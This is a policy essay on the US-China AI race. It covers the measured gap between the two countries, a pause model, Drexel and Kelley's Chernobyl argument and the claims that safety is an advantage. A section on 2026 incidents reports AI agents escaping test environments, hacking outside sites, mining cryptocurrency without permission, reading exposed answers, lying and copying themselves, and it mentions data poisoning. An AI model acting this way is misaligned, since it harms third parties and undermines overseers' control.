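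Toner, Xiao and Ding thought that Chinese teams mostly reproduced and adjusted work published abroad. They compared China to a slower cyclist who coasts behind the leaders, out of the wind. If the leaders slowed down, China would probably slow down too, so the United States would lose much less of its lead by pausing or regulating AI.

The claim that China was far behind conflicted, at least in the short run, with the claim that it would slow down when America did. A country two years behind can keep using published research after the leader stops. If Chinese teams were copying papers from 2021, nothing American companies did in the second half of 2023 would have taken those papers away. The argument that China would slow down too is stronger if China is close behind and needs a steady supply of new ideas, or if American companies stop publishing their methods.

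By 2026 some of the copying had become more direct. American companies accused Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Chan took this seriously but did not think it fully explained Chinese progress, because distillation can only improve a model so far and American researchers recognize real innovations in Chinese technical papers. A pause on training new models would not stop distillation while existing models stayed on sale.

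### Censorship and Chinese regulation

Toner, Xiao and Ding replied to Schmidt that China was in fact stopping things because of regulation. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that his country's language models could not even count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine, and 89 refers to the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. Developers everywhere have only crude methods for controlling what a model says, so a company that must avoid a long list of subjects ends up with a less useful chatbot. China's penalties for mistakes make companies especially cautious.

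Formal regulations in force since January 2023 also required providers to "dispel rumors" that users spread with their products. A draft rule from April would have made developers verify the truth of both their training text and their models' output. Developers collect enormous quantities of training text from the web, so it is hard to see how anyone could have complied in full. But governments often change drafts after hearing from companies.

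The rules delayed Chinese companies but were not a lasting obstacle for them as a group. *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, an article from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that heavy state requirements gave Chinese models a late start. The first eight approved models reached the public only in August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT, but the article reports that the list of approved models then grew to 117.

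China's AI regulations complicate the arguments of both sides in the American debate. Opponents of regulation cannot easily say that China races ahead without rules, since Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wrote in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (July 2023) that Beijing led the way in AI regulation. But Toner, Xiao and Ding used the slowing effect of Chinese rules as a reason not to worry about American ones. They therefore had to explain why American rules would not have the same effect, and their only answer was one sentence saying that carefully designed regulation need not obstruct innovation. China's censorship rules are admittedly a poor guide to how much safety rules would slow development.

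### The measured lead, 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI has since compared American and Chinese models using an index that combines many tests of ability. It measured the gap on any given day as the time since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model released by that day. From 2023 to December 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model that led the index was American.

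A Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. If "two or three years behind" meant that China would need that long to match what America had in 2023, the estimate was at least ten months too long. It could still have been right if it meant that Chinese models in June 2023 were only as good as American models from two or three years earlier. Epoch AI's data cannot test that reading because they start in January 2023, too late to measure a two-year lag that June.

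If the estimate was right in that second sense, the best Chinese models in June 2023 matched American models from mid-2020 or mid-2021. Eleven months later, the best Chinese models matched the American model of March 2023. Chinese developers would have covered 21 to 33 months of American progress in that time, without the help of an American pause. The image of the coasting cyclist leaves out that followers can move faster than leaders because they know what works.

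The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 changed American opinion. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models, and R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes the release as a moment when China's ability surprised America. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, above the 134 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had updated three months earlier, but it did not take the overall lead. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, a much weaker model. This weakens arguments that predict the quality of Chinese models from the number of chips China has.

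Toner, Xiao and Ding had warned against the opposite kind of surprise. They wrote that American officials made policy during the Cold War on the basis of a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and that both turned out to be fictional. These are good examples of exaggeration, but American officials also underestimated the Soviet Union, whose first atomic test, in 1949, came sooner than most of them expected. Mistakes in both directions are a reason to measure the gap with China, but they are little help in predicting which way the next mistake will go.

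Measurements from 2026 put the gap at under a year, though they differ depending on who chose the tests. In April the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as good as American ones released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) added tests that are not public and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it judged that the American lead is usually about eight months. It compared only released models, so its estimate leaves out any that either side was keeping back. Chan told Congress the same month that Chinese models were behind by "several months or more".

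The argument started again in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. K3 beat the American model GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, as the commentator scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. British and American government testers found K3 well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

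Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already measured the lag in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure from a smaller number of simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI warned that the results do not show the lag in other abilities.

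AISI compared *open* models, which anyone can download, with *closed* ones, which people can use only through the developer. The open models it tested were Chinese and the closed ones American, so the result is some evidence about those Chinese models. But it does not measure China against America, because a Chinese company can keep a model closed and an American one can publish it. Epoch AI's figure of four months since January 2026 is also a gap between open and closed models. People who quote it as China's distance from America are making a mistake, though an easy one, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

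When progress is fast, a lead of eight months can also mean a large difference in what the two countries' models can do. In CAISI's results, the odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high for GPT-5.5, the newest American model, as for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### What a six-month pause would leave

Suppose that American companies stop improving their best models for six months, and that Chinese companies do not stop. Suppose also that before the pause the two were improving at the same speed, so that the lead was steady. The lead afterwards depends on how much of China's progress relies on new American work. If *d* is the share of Chinese progress that stops when American progress stops, then

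lead after the pause = lead before − 6 × (1 − *d*)

An independent follower has *d* = 0 and gains the full six months. A follower that mostly copies might have *d* = 0.8 and gain only about one month. The 0.8 is illustrative, because nobody has measured it.

| Estimate of the lead | Months before the pause | Months left, independent follower | Months left, follower that mostly copies |
|---|---|---|---|
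| Toner, Xiao and Ding, June 2023 | 24 to 36 | 18 to 30 | 23 to 35 |
| Epoch AI, time to pass GPT-4 | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Epoch AI, average for 2023 to 2025 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| CAISI, 2026 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| AISI, 2026, hacking tasks only, Chinese open models against American closed ones | 4 to 7 | −2 to 1 | 3 to 6 |

A negative number means that China would be ahead.

Given the lead that Toner, Xiao and Ding estimated, it hardly matters whether China was copying. A six-month pause would have left at least a year and a half of that lead. Even if Chinese developers moved two or three times as fast as American ones, as the earlier calculation suggests they may have, the United States would still have led by 12 to 18 months after the pause. Senator Rounds's fear that a six-month pause could put America behind by as much as a year makes sense only if America had almost no lead before it.

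With the American leads of 2025 and 2026, the answer depends almost entirely on how much the follower relies on copying American work. An independent follower would be about level after six months, while one that needs new American work would gain very little. The last column of the table probably favors the United States too much. A follower seven months behind has seven months of existing American work to imitate, so it could keep up its pace through nearly the whole pause and stall only once it had caught up. On the other hand, the pause letter would have allowed research on smaller models to continue, and American companies would have come out of the six months with ideas they had not yet used.

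The same calculation is more useful for judging ordinary regulation. A safety test that delays a release by two weeks shortens a country's lead by at most that much, so the country would keep most of its lead whether it was three years or seven months ahead.

### Adoption instead of invention

Ding had another reason to doubt that the country with the best model would win, which he developed separately from the Foreign Affairs essay. He studies diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention. He thinks a country gains power from a general technology such as electricity or AI more by using it widely than by inventing it first. He presented this research to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2023) in testimony that September. An article in the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, similarly argued that analysts who judge China by its research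 and innovation exaggerate its challenge to American leadership. It used a 2020 report by Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison as an example.

If Ding is right, a pause on training would set the United States back even less than the table suggests, because businesses could go on adopting the models they already have. But under his theory, some regulation looks more harmful. People worried about bias and privacy usually want rules about how hospitals, banks or factories may use AI, and those rules would affect adoption directly. Licensing the few companies that train the largest models would matter less.

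Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence than about using AI in manufacturing, health care and government, which suggests that Beijing agrees with Ding about what matters. Chinese models had passed American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, and the head of Airbnb said his company's customer service relied heavily on Qwen, a model from Alibaba. Downloads mostly show what software developers around the world like, so they are weak evidence that Chinese factories and hospitals use AI well, which Ding doubted. They are better evidence for Shyam Sankar's fear that the world would come to use Chinese models, which are popular because they are cheap and open.

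### How much of the argument is left

The description of 2023 is fairly accurate. Chinese companies were behind, some of their best-known projects were less impressive than the headlines, and no Chinese model passed GPT-4 for more than a year. The figure for the lag is doubtful, and it misled anyone who read it as a forecast. Toner, Xiao and Ding allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner", but they treated this as a remote prospect. Their claim that China trailed by "years, not months" was also wrong if it meant that China would take years to catch up.

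They offered little support for the claim that regulation need not slow companies down, and it has not been properly tested since. China's experience is probably the best evidence. Its companies worked under stricter rules than American ones and still narrowed the gap, which suggests that heavy regulation delays companies by months. But those rules mainly governed what companies could offer the public, and a law that limited training itself might delay them longer.

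The recommendation to regulate AI in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" is sounder than the reason given for it, that China was too far behind for regulation to matter. The article urged Congress to give legal force to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks, and to settle what auditors should check and who pays when something goes wrong. Little of this would delay the training of a new model for long. The article also noted that AI companies were asking for regulation, whereas Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned Congress five years earlier that breaking up his company would help its Chinese rivals. This support is weaker than it seems, because the companies could ask for rules in general and still fight the particular ones that cost them money.

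Supporters of regulation who argued that America could regulate because China was weak gave their opponents an argument to use once China got stronger. Navigating AI Risks was more careful in 2023, agreeing only that the United States could "currently" regulate and keep its lead. After DeepSeek, supporters who had relied on a lead of two or three years needed a different argument. The low cost of most of the proposed rules would have been a better one from the start.

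## The argument that an AI disaster was most likely to happen in China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, researchers at the defense think tank CNAS, thought China was dangerous even while it was behind in AI, whereas Toner, Xiao and Ding thought its weakness made American regulation safe. Drexel and Kelley (2023) wrote in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, an essay for Foreign Affairs, that "the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China" and that the harm could spread well beyond China's borders. CNAS posted the essay on 30 May, the same day as the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

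Drexel and Kelley set aside the fear of superhuman AI and wrote about near-term accidents, such as a cyberattack that spreads out of control and shuts down power grids. They compared AI to nuclear power. People in the Cold War worried mostly about the arms race, but the worst nuclear disaster of the period happened in 1986 at a power station in Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. A flawed reactor design and operator errors caused it, and the government made it worse by handling the emergency badly. Drexel and Kelley thought AI analysts were making a similar mistake by watching the arms race and overlooking accidents.

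They gave four reasons to expect the AI version of Chernobyl in China:

- Ambition. Beijing wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, and they argued that countries trying to catch up take more risks than countries already ahead. Their main precedent was Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which an estimated 30 million people starved.
- A loose safety culture. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of human embryos, which produced the first gene-edited babies. By their account he won praise at home until foreign outrage made the government turn on him. He went to prison and later returned to research.
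- Mismanaged crises. Officials hide bad news to protect their careers. China covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, then spent $850 million on systems meant to prevent a repeat. In January 2020 seven million people still left Wuhan before the government acknowledged that COVID-19 spread from person to person.
- Suppressed memory of disasters, which they called "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, the authorities buried the wreckage. People who never hear about accidents cannot demand better safety, and in Drexel and Kelley's view this is why the Chinese public is so optimistic about technology.

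The evidence on crises is by far the strongest of the four. It covers several decades and several kinds of emergency, and the response to COVID-19 came after reforms meant to fix the problem. The case of He Jiankui is harder to interpret, because one scientist's secret experiment reveals little about what his government would have allowed. None of the argument's near-term examples of software risk came from China. They were the 2010 "flash crash" on American stock markets, a drug-research AI system that designed chemical weapons, and NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that infected computers around the world.

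### How the argument joined the two worries

Drexel and Kelley's argument removed the conflict between caution about AI and competition with China. If a disaster is most likely to start in China, keeping dangerous technology out of the country both reduces the risk of catastrophe and protects the American lead.

Drexel and Kelley therefore wanted government and industry to restrict the flow to China of AI research that is easy to turn into weapons, including through joint ventures and Chinese investment. They also wanted American diplomats to promote global safety standards, and the United States to monitor advanced laboratories around the world and plan for accidents that cross borders. The essay does not mention chips, but in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Drexel called the chip export restrictions "a step in that direction", meaning toward limiting China's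 access to the most dangerous abilities. He did not expect China to follow international norms without solid verification, so he relied more on monitoring. Kelley thought democracies should write the norms anyway, to have a standard for judging behavior.

Most of these measures would limit what China can build but do little about the four causes. Restricting chips would not make local officials quicker to report bad news. By Drexel and Kelley's own reasoning, it might increase the danger, because they thought challengers take risks when they feel behind, and restrictions are meant to keep China behind. Monitoring fits their argument better, since it could give Washington a warning that Beijing might withhold. But the precedent they cited is mixed. The United States has monitored Chinese biological laboratories, and nobody has yet settled whether COVID-19 came from one.

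### What the survey asked

Drexel and Kelley wrote that only 35 percent of Americans believed AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with nearly four in five Chinese. The figures come from *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos defined AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence" and asked people how much they agreed or disagreed with the statement "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 78 percent agreed, the highest share among the 28 countries surveyed.

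This question concerns products, not accidents or catastrophe. Ipsos asked it in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. It warned in its press release, *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development* (2022), that its Chinese sample of about 1,000 people was more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. That probably explains only a small part of the 43-point gap between China and the United States, because across all countries the most educated people were 14 points more likely to agree than the least educated.

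The essay's explanation for the gap is a bigger problem. Drexel and Kelley blamed Chinese policies that hide disasters from the public. But 71 percent of Indians and 70 percent of Peruvians also agreed with the statement, and both countries have a much freer press than China. Ipsos found that people in emerging economies were generally more positive about AI than people in rich ones, which suggests that economic growth matters more than censorship.

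Chinese respondents evidently liked AI products, but they were not especially relaxed about AI going wrong. The World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023) reported a later Ipsos survey in which an average of 27 percent of people across 34 countries thought a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world in 2023. The figure for China was significantly higher.

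Public optimism, even if measured perfectly, is a poor guide to what happens in laboratories, because the public does not run them. Drexel and Kelley mentioned surveys suggesting that engineers in American AI laboratories were, if anything, more safety-conscious than other Americans, but offered no comparable survey from China. Kelley conceded in the interview that optimism "alone doesn't necessarily make for a more dangerous environment". She was worried instead about the safety culture and the secrecy behind it, so the survey of public optimism matters less to the argument than its place in the essay suggests.

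### Chinese rules and Chinese safety institutions

Drexel and Kelley expected critics to point out that Beijing regulated AI more than Washington did. They replied that much of its AI legislation aimed only to keep companies obedient and competitive, and to suppress information that threatened the regime. This was mostly fair for 2023, since a chatbot could satisfy censors and still help someone make a pathogen. But the same rules let Beijing keep a model from the public, a general power that no American agency had, and Beijing could use that power for safety if it came to worry about catastrophe.

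Drexel and Kelley doubted China's commitment to AI safety. Drexel knew that some Chinese nationals had signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, but thought it unclear whether people like them had any influence. Kelley asked whether China's support for international standards was "all for show."

Chinese experts who worried about catastrophic AI risk gained standing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traced their network to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Singer and his co-authors thought Chinese participation in the extinction statement and in Britain's 2023 summit had helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China. In February 2025 the network launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI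 safety institutes. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Based on dozens of interviews, Singer and his co-authors judged that these experts' concern about catastrophe appeared genuine.

The association's main job, however, was to represent China abroad. Some of its members tested models, including for whether they would help users create dangerous chemicals, but the association itself did not. It placed no binding safety requirements on Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues thought the Communist Party's support came largely from a wish to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was economic growth. So in 2025 the answer to Kelley's question was probably "partly". The American side of the comparison had also changed by then. The American institute had a new name and an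 uncertain future, and the administration was stressing AI's opportunities more than its dangers.

In September 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that the gap between AI's progress and its safeguards was widening. Its example involved an American company, OpenAI. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' site and used it to swap test answers and ways around restrictions. A ministry that publishes such a warning does not have the blithe attitude that Drexel and Kelley described. They would have predicted its choice of a foreign example, but one would expect the same choice if there were no Chinese case to report.

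### Where the accidents happened

Another objection to the essay was that the most capable models, and therefore the riskiest ones, were American. Drexel and Kelley answered that others could steal or copy these models, remove their safety features and adapt them in dangerous ways. China's lag is therefore not enough reason to feel safe. But the danger then depends partly on how well American companies guard their models, and the essay recommends nothing specific about that. Jason Matheny had told the Senate a month earlier that laboratory security was the best argument for a pause.

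Drexel and Kelley also allowed that America's leading role gave the United States a "high risk of costly failures", and that China's push had not yet produced any AI crisis. The serious failures that became public in 2026 were American. *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covered the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and its account broadly matches what the companies disclosed. Among the closest Chinese cases, ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) describes one involving Alibaba, AI Under Heaven's *Who's Afraid of Kimi-K3?* describes one involving Moonshot, and the business outlet Inc. Russia reported an attempted break-in.

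| Developer of the model | What happened in 2026 | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face raised the alarm |
| Anthropic | Models reached the systems of three organizations after someone left internet access open by mistake | Anthropic found it |
| Meta | A model hacked another company during a security test | Meta confirmed it |
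| Developers affiliated with Alibaba | A model connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency | The developers found it |
| Moonshot AI | In an American start-up's test, Kimi K3 read the answers on a site that the start-up had left accessible | The start-up announced it |
| Unknown, presumably Chinese | Agents in Tencent's cloud tried about 2,800 times to get into Amap, Alibaba's map service, with no sign that they reached closed systems | Outside researchers reported it |

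The table is evidence against the claim that accidents are most likely to begin in China. The American companies had the stronger reputation for safety, but they still left connections open and ran hacking tests with safeguards switched off. Britain's AI Security Institute tested seven models under similarly permissive conditions and counted 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. A break-in requires skill as well as carelessness, and American models were more skilled in 2026.

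The incidents weaken the claim about crises much less. Hugging Face could speak publicly about the attack, OpenAI published a report on it and paused some training, and the known cases caused no lasting harm. In these respects the incidents are more like the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down but released little radiation, than like Chernobyl. But American openness had limits. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, an OpenAI executive apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry after the company's agents accessed government websites, and admitted that the company should have told the government sooner.

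### What silence in China could hide

*China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described a review of more than 200 documents. The journalists found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models lied, copied themselves or pushed against their limits, mostly in controlled experiments. Chinese programmers or companies had developed or operated many, but not all, of these agents. The journalists found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped to the wider internet on its own. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American nonprofit, described the behaviour as "the same warning signs US labs are seeing, in less capable systems".

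A lack of reported AI incidents means less in China, where companies have little reason to publish them. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, written for the Australian think tank ASPI, that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law has no general disclosure requirement either, so the two countries differ mostly in what companies choose to reveal and what the government lets them reveal. Many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. One of them, Z.ai, took down its public list of the software flaws its model had found and now sends new findings to state databases. The technical papers that Colville read describe agents that exploited network access they already had and sometimes crashed a laboratory's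 own systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking an outside organization.

Whether an incident involving a Chinese agent would become public depends on the victim. If a Chinese agent did to a foreign company what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, the company could report it, though it might not know whose agent it was. An incident like Anthropic's, which was discovered only when the company checked its own tests, could stay secret for years in China. An attack on another Chinese company might also stay secret, but the Amap attempts became public even though neither Tencent nor Alibaba commented. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that no Chinese agent has carried out a large attack abroad, but poor evidence about smaller incidents.

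The record will become more informative as Chinese models improve. The AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models, which were Chinese, were four to seven months behind American ones at hacking. If that gap holds, by early 2027 Chinese laboratories should be testing models about as good at hacking as the American models of summer 2026. Until then, the scarcity of Chinese break-ins may be due as much to weaker models as to better safety, and Drexel and Kelley's claim about safety culture will remain largely untested.

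## The claim that safety and reliability are advantages

If a careless country is more likely to have accidents, a careful one ought to gain something from its care. Several Americans argued in 2023 that it would. This was a convenient thing to believe, because it meant that the United States could be cautious and still win. They had at least four different gains in mind:

- **Reliable systems fight better.** Michèle Flournoy, who headed the Pentagon's policy office from 2009 to 2012 and by 2023 chaired CNAS, argued this in *AI Is Already at War*, an essay in the November/December issue of Foreign Affairs (2023). An AI system that misreads what it sees may kill the wrong people or fail when soldiers need it. Evidence that armies with poorly tested AI did just as well in battle would count against her.
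- **Guardrails win allies.** Jason Matheny told the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in April that America's democratic allies were looking to it for guidance. If they saw it as "the beacon for safety and security considerations", he thought, this would win friends and help democracies set the norms. He would be wrong if allies wrote their rules without waiting for Washington, or simply bought whatever was cheapest.
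- **Trusted products spread faster.** The newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued that people and companies would not widely adopt AI until they trusted it, and that regulation could create the trust. Rapid adoption of products that everyone knows to be unreliable would count against this.
- **Secured models are harder to steal.** Matheny wanted Pentagon contracts to require AI developers to protect their models, so that competitors could not take what Americans had built. If rivals caught up without stealing anything, this protection would be worth less than he hoped.

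A person can believe any one of these and reject the other three. Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the hearing, separated reliability from the rest. He thought that commercial and military customers both wanted reliable software, but that the Pentagon also needed applications it could trust more. He meant that people should understand the logic behind an algorithm and that strict rules should prevent its misuse. These are separate standards, since people can misuse a program they understand.

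### Finding a tank in the snow

Shyam Sankar of Palantir told the same hearing that AI models seemed magical under the right conditions and became "moronic" just outside them, and that self-driving cars still could not handle snow. Flournoy thought the danger was greatest when a military took AI developed for one situation and used it in another without enough testing. For example, a system that finds tanks in drone pictures might fail in conditions it was not developed for.

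A system's performance in its worst conditions matters more in war than in civilian use, because an enemy can choose when to attack. In a hypothetical example, System A identifies vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time in clear weather but only 50 percent of the time in snow, while System B is right 80 percent of the time in any weather. If it snows one day in four, A is right about 84 percent of the time overall, so a buyer comparing averages would choose it. But an enemy who learns about the weakness can wait for snow, when A is right only half the time and B is still right 80 percent of the time.

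Matheny and Josh Lospinoso of Shift5 wanted the United States to look for such weaknesses in other countries' models. Matheny suggested corrupting the data that rivals train on and feeding their models inputs designed to fool them. Flournoy worried that an enemy might use the same methods to make an American system target a civilian vehicle, which would kill innocent people and damage American credibility.

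In this example, safety and performance mostly coincide, because a strike on a school bus also wastes a missile and leaves the tank intact. But the operator must decide how sure the system has to be before it flags a target, and a stricter setting protects civilians while missing more tanks. Better recognition reduces this tradeoff but does not remove it. Flournoy wrote that the bar for safety had to stay very high wherever AI plays a part in the use of force, so she was asking commanders to give up some effectiveness.

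### Sankar's case for fielding early

Sankar agreed that the models were brittle, but he told the senators that the Pentagon should "field to learn to win", which meant giving AI to its users as early as possible and improving it with them. He compared this to learning to swim by jumping in at the deep end. He had visited Ukraine that February and reported that its forces were adopting in days what could take the American government years.

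His best evidence was Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video with AI. He said no one discovered that the data was garbage until the algorithms existed. Matheny similarly said that the hard part of Maven was cleaning the data and getting networks to communicate. An office that insisted on perfect data before starting might never have discovered the flaws in its data.

Lospinoso thought the internet was a warning against this approach. Its builders put function first and security later, and he said the country now spent hundreds of billions of dollars on cybersecurity to make up for it. He wanted to fix the known weaknesses in AI before anyone deployed it broadly. In one of his examples, a self-driving car mistakes a stop sign with a few dots stuck on it for a green light.

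Flournoy's objection was more political. She predicted that after the first disastrous decision by an AI system, troops would not trust it and lawmakers would probably suspend or ban it. Fielding AI early could therefore delay its adoption. She disclosed in the essay that she had advised two companies whose AI products she used as examples. But those companies would presumably have liked quick sales, so her call for more testing was not the obvious one for an industry adviser to make.

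Sankar's advice is sound for some uses and reckless for others. People can learn from using a system when its mistakes are frequent, visible and minor. The military was already using AI to predict when ships and jets would need maintenance, and if a wrong prediction led someone to order the wrong part, the military could learn from it with little harm. This approach doesn't work for a failure that happens once in ten years and starts a war. Sankar seemed to accept some of this. He praised the makers of self-driving cars for adding autonomy gradually, and he wanted testers to attack the models to find where they broke.

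The harder objection to testing is that a rival may skip it. Flournoy thought that the first military to master AI would gain "exponential" advantages, and that China might not accept the same ethical limits on fully autonomous weapons. If she was right, an army that spent a year on tests could face an enemy with worse software but a year's more practice using it. This is a serious worry in wartime, because the side that tolerates more accidents can also learn from them. In peacetime, a rival that skips testing learns much less, because nobody is trying to fool its systems.

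Flournoy's answer was "responsible speed". The Pentagon did not have enough people who could test and evaluate AI, so she wanted it to hire more of them and build shared testing tools. That would shorten the wait but not eliminate it, because a system that has to work in snow must be tested in snow or in a very good simulation of it.

### Whether guardrails won allies

Matheny hoped the United States could be a "first mover" on some guardrails, but it was already late on others. Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed out in June 2023 that China had binding rules for generative AI and that the European Union was close to passing its AI Act. They thought regulation was where America was most at risk of falling behind. The think tank Third Way made the same complaint a year later in *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, although it expected America's legal system to be an advantage in the end.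 Chinese officials apply vague laws unpredictably, and a crackdown that began in 2020 wiped $1.1 trillion off the value of the country's technology companies.

Third Way's argument is a good one for the rule of law but not really for safety, because investors who like predictable laws would be just as happy with a predictable law that required very little of AI companies.

Most of the world has also agreed on AI norms without the leading country, which weakens the claim that leading in AI lets a country set them. Flournoy mentioned with approval that 193 countries had endorsed a global agreement on the ethics of AI in November 2021. This was a recommendation from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, and the United States was not a member at the time. The agreement was easy to sign because it was not binding, but following the United States as a beacon would be voluntary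 too.

Matheny's claim that strong guardrails would win the United States friends is untested, because the country did not adopt them. The administration that took office in 2025 focused on AI's opportunities instead. The most one can say against the claim is that American policy has not depended on it.

### Whether trust sold products

Navigating AI Risks supported its claim about trust with the history of credit cards. In the early 1970s, card companies held customers responsible for fraudulent charges, even on stolen cards. After Congress limited customers' liability in 1974, people trusted cards more and the industry grew. The payment networks, which now bore the losses, developed one of the first commercial uses of neural networks to spot suspicious purchases. This is a strong example because the law put the cost of fraud on the companies best able to prevent it.

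The newsletter's other cases are about losing trust. Public anger after the 2011 accident at Fukushima devastated Japan's nuclear industry. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew for more than 20 years without a death, but low passenger numbers after its one fatal crash helped end its service. (The newsletter dates the crash to 2003, when the airlines retired the plane, but it happened in 2000.) These cases show that an accident can ruin a technology, but not that customers will pay more for safety before an accident happens.

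ChatGPT fits the claim poorly. Manchin described its success as seemingly overnight, and a month later Sam Altman warned another Senate panel that it tended to produce false or misleading results, as Klare and Rostampour reported. Few people waited for a trustworthy version. People will use an unreliable product if its mistakes do little harm and are easy to check, as when it drafts an email. Trust probably matters more as the stakes rise, as in a hospital or an air force.

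Ding also argued that countries adopt technologies faster when engineering skill is widespread, decisions are decentralized and there is no older system to replace. Chinese consumers took up digital payments quickly because they had few credit cards to give up. Digital payments therefore did not need the kind of consumer-protection law that had helped credit cards spread.

Ding also said in June 2023 that open-source techniques speed up adoption but were not available to Chinese companies. By 2026, however, nearly all the leading Chinese models were open. Price and openness explain their lead in downloads, and Airbnb's choice of Alibaba's Qwen, much more than safety does.

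This is the best evidence against the idea that safer products win the market, but it has limits. Airbnb has less to lose from a chatbot's mistake than a power company would. Some buyers may also see openness as a kind of safety, because a company that runs a model on its own computers keeps its customers' data in-house, and the supplier cannot take the model away.

Some American companies also publish models that customers can run this way, but the leading American models are closed and do not offer this assurance. When the White House shut down two new Anthropic models over a weak safeguard in June 2026, it did roughly what Flournoy had predicted policymakers would do after an AI failure. Anthropic lost sales because of the weak safeguard, which supports her argument. But the shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that Washington cannot turn off, even if it is less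 safe.

For armed forces the evidence is much thinner. Governments seldom explain in public why they chose one weapon over another. An American ally that avoids Chinese AI may be worried about spying or about offending Washington, so its purchase of an American system would reveal little about whether it valued American testing. Better evidence would come from an army that could buy comparable systems from two friendly countries and chose the safer one even though the other was cheaper.

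### The comparison with medicines

In *How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe*, published in Foreign Affairs in August 2023, Markus Anderljung and Paul Scharre compared AI to regulated industries. They conceded that strict rules would slow development and could delay or kill billion-dollar models. But they argued that medicines and nuclear power had made "massive progress" under regulation, and that the public would be even more suspicious of vaccines without strong state oversight. Medicines are a better example than nuclear power, which is a strange choice because its supporters often blame regulation for how few reactors America builds.

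Regulation helps drug companies sell their products, because doctors have to believe that a drug is the right one before they prescribe it and insurers have to believe that it is worth paying for. According to the AI Now Institute's *Premarket assessment*, US scrutiny of drugs also assures buyers in other countries that the drugs are safe and effective. If regulators scrutinized AI in the same way, their approval might help American companies sell it abroad.

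The drug industry's later history is less encouraging. Bollyky (2026) told a House committee in July that American policies meant to lower drug prices had opened the market to cheap generic imports, and that China had since become a major force in new medicines by largely the same methods it had used for generics. According to *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026), a report by the think tank ITIF, China's drug market grew from about $179 billion in 2010 to $413 billion in 2024. About 30 percent of the world's leading academic researchers in the field worked in China between 2019 and 2023, compared with 27 percent in the United States. ITIF thinks China could take the lead within a decade if these trends continue.

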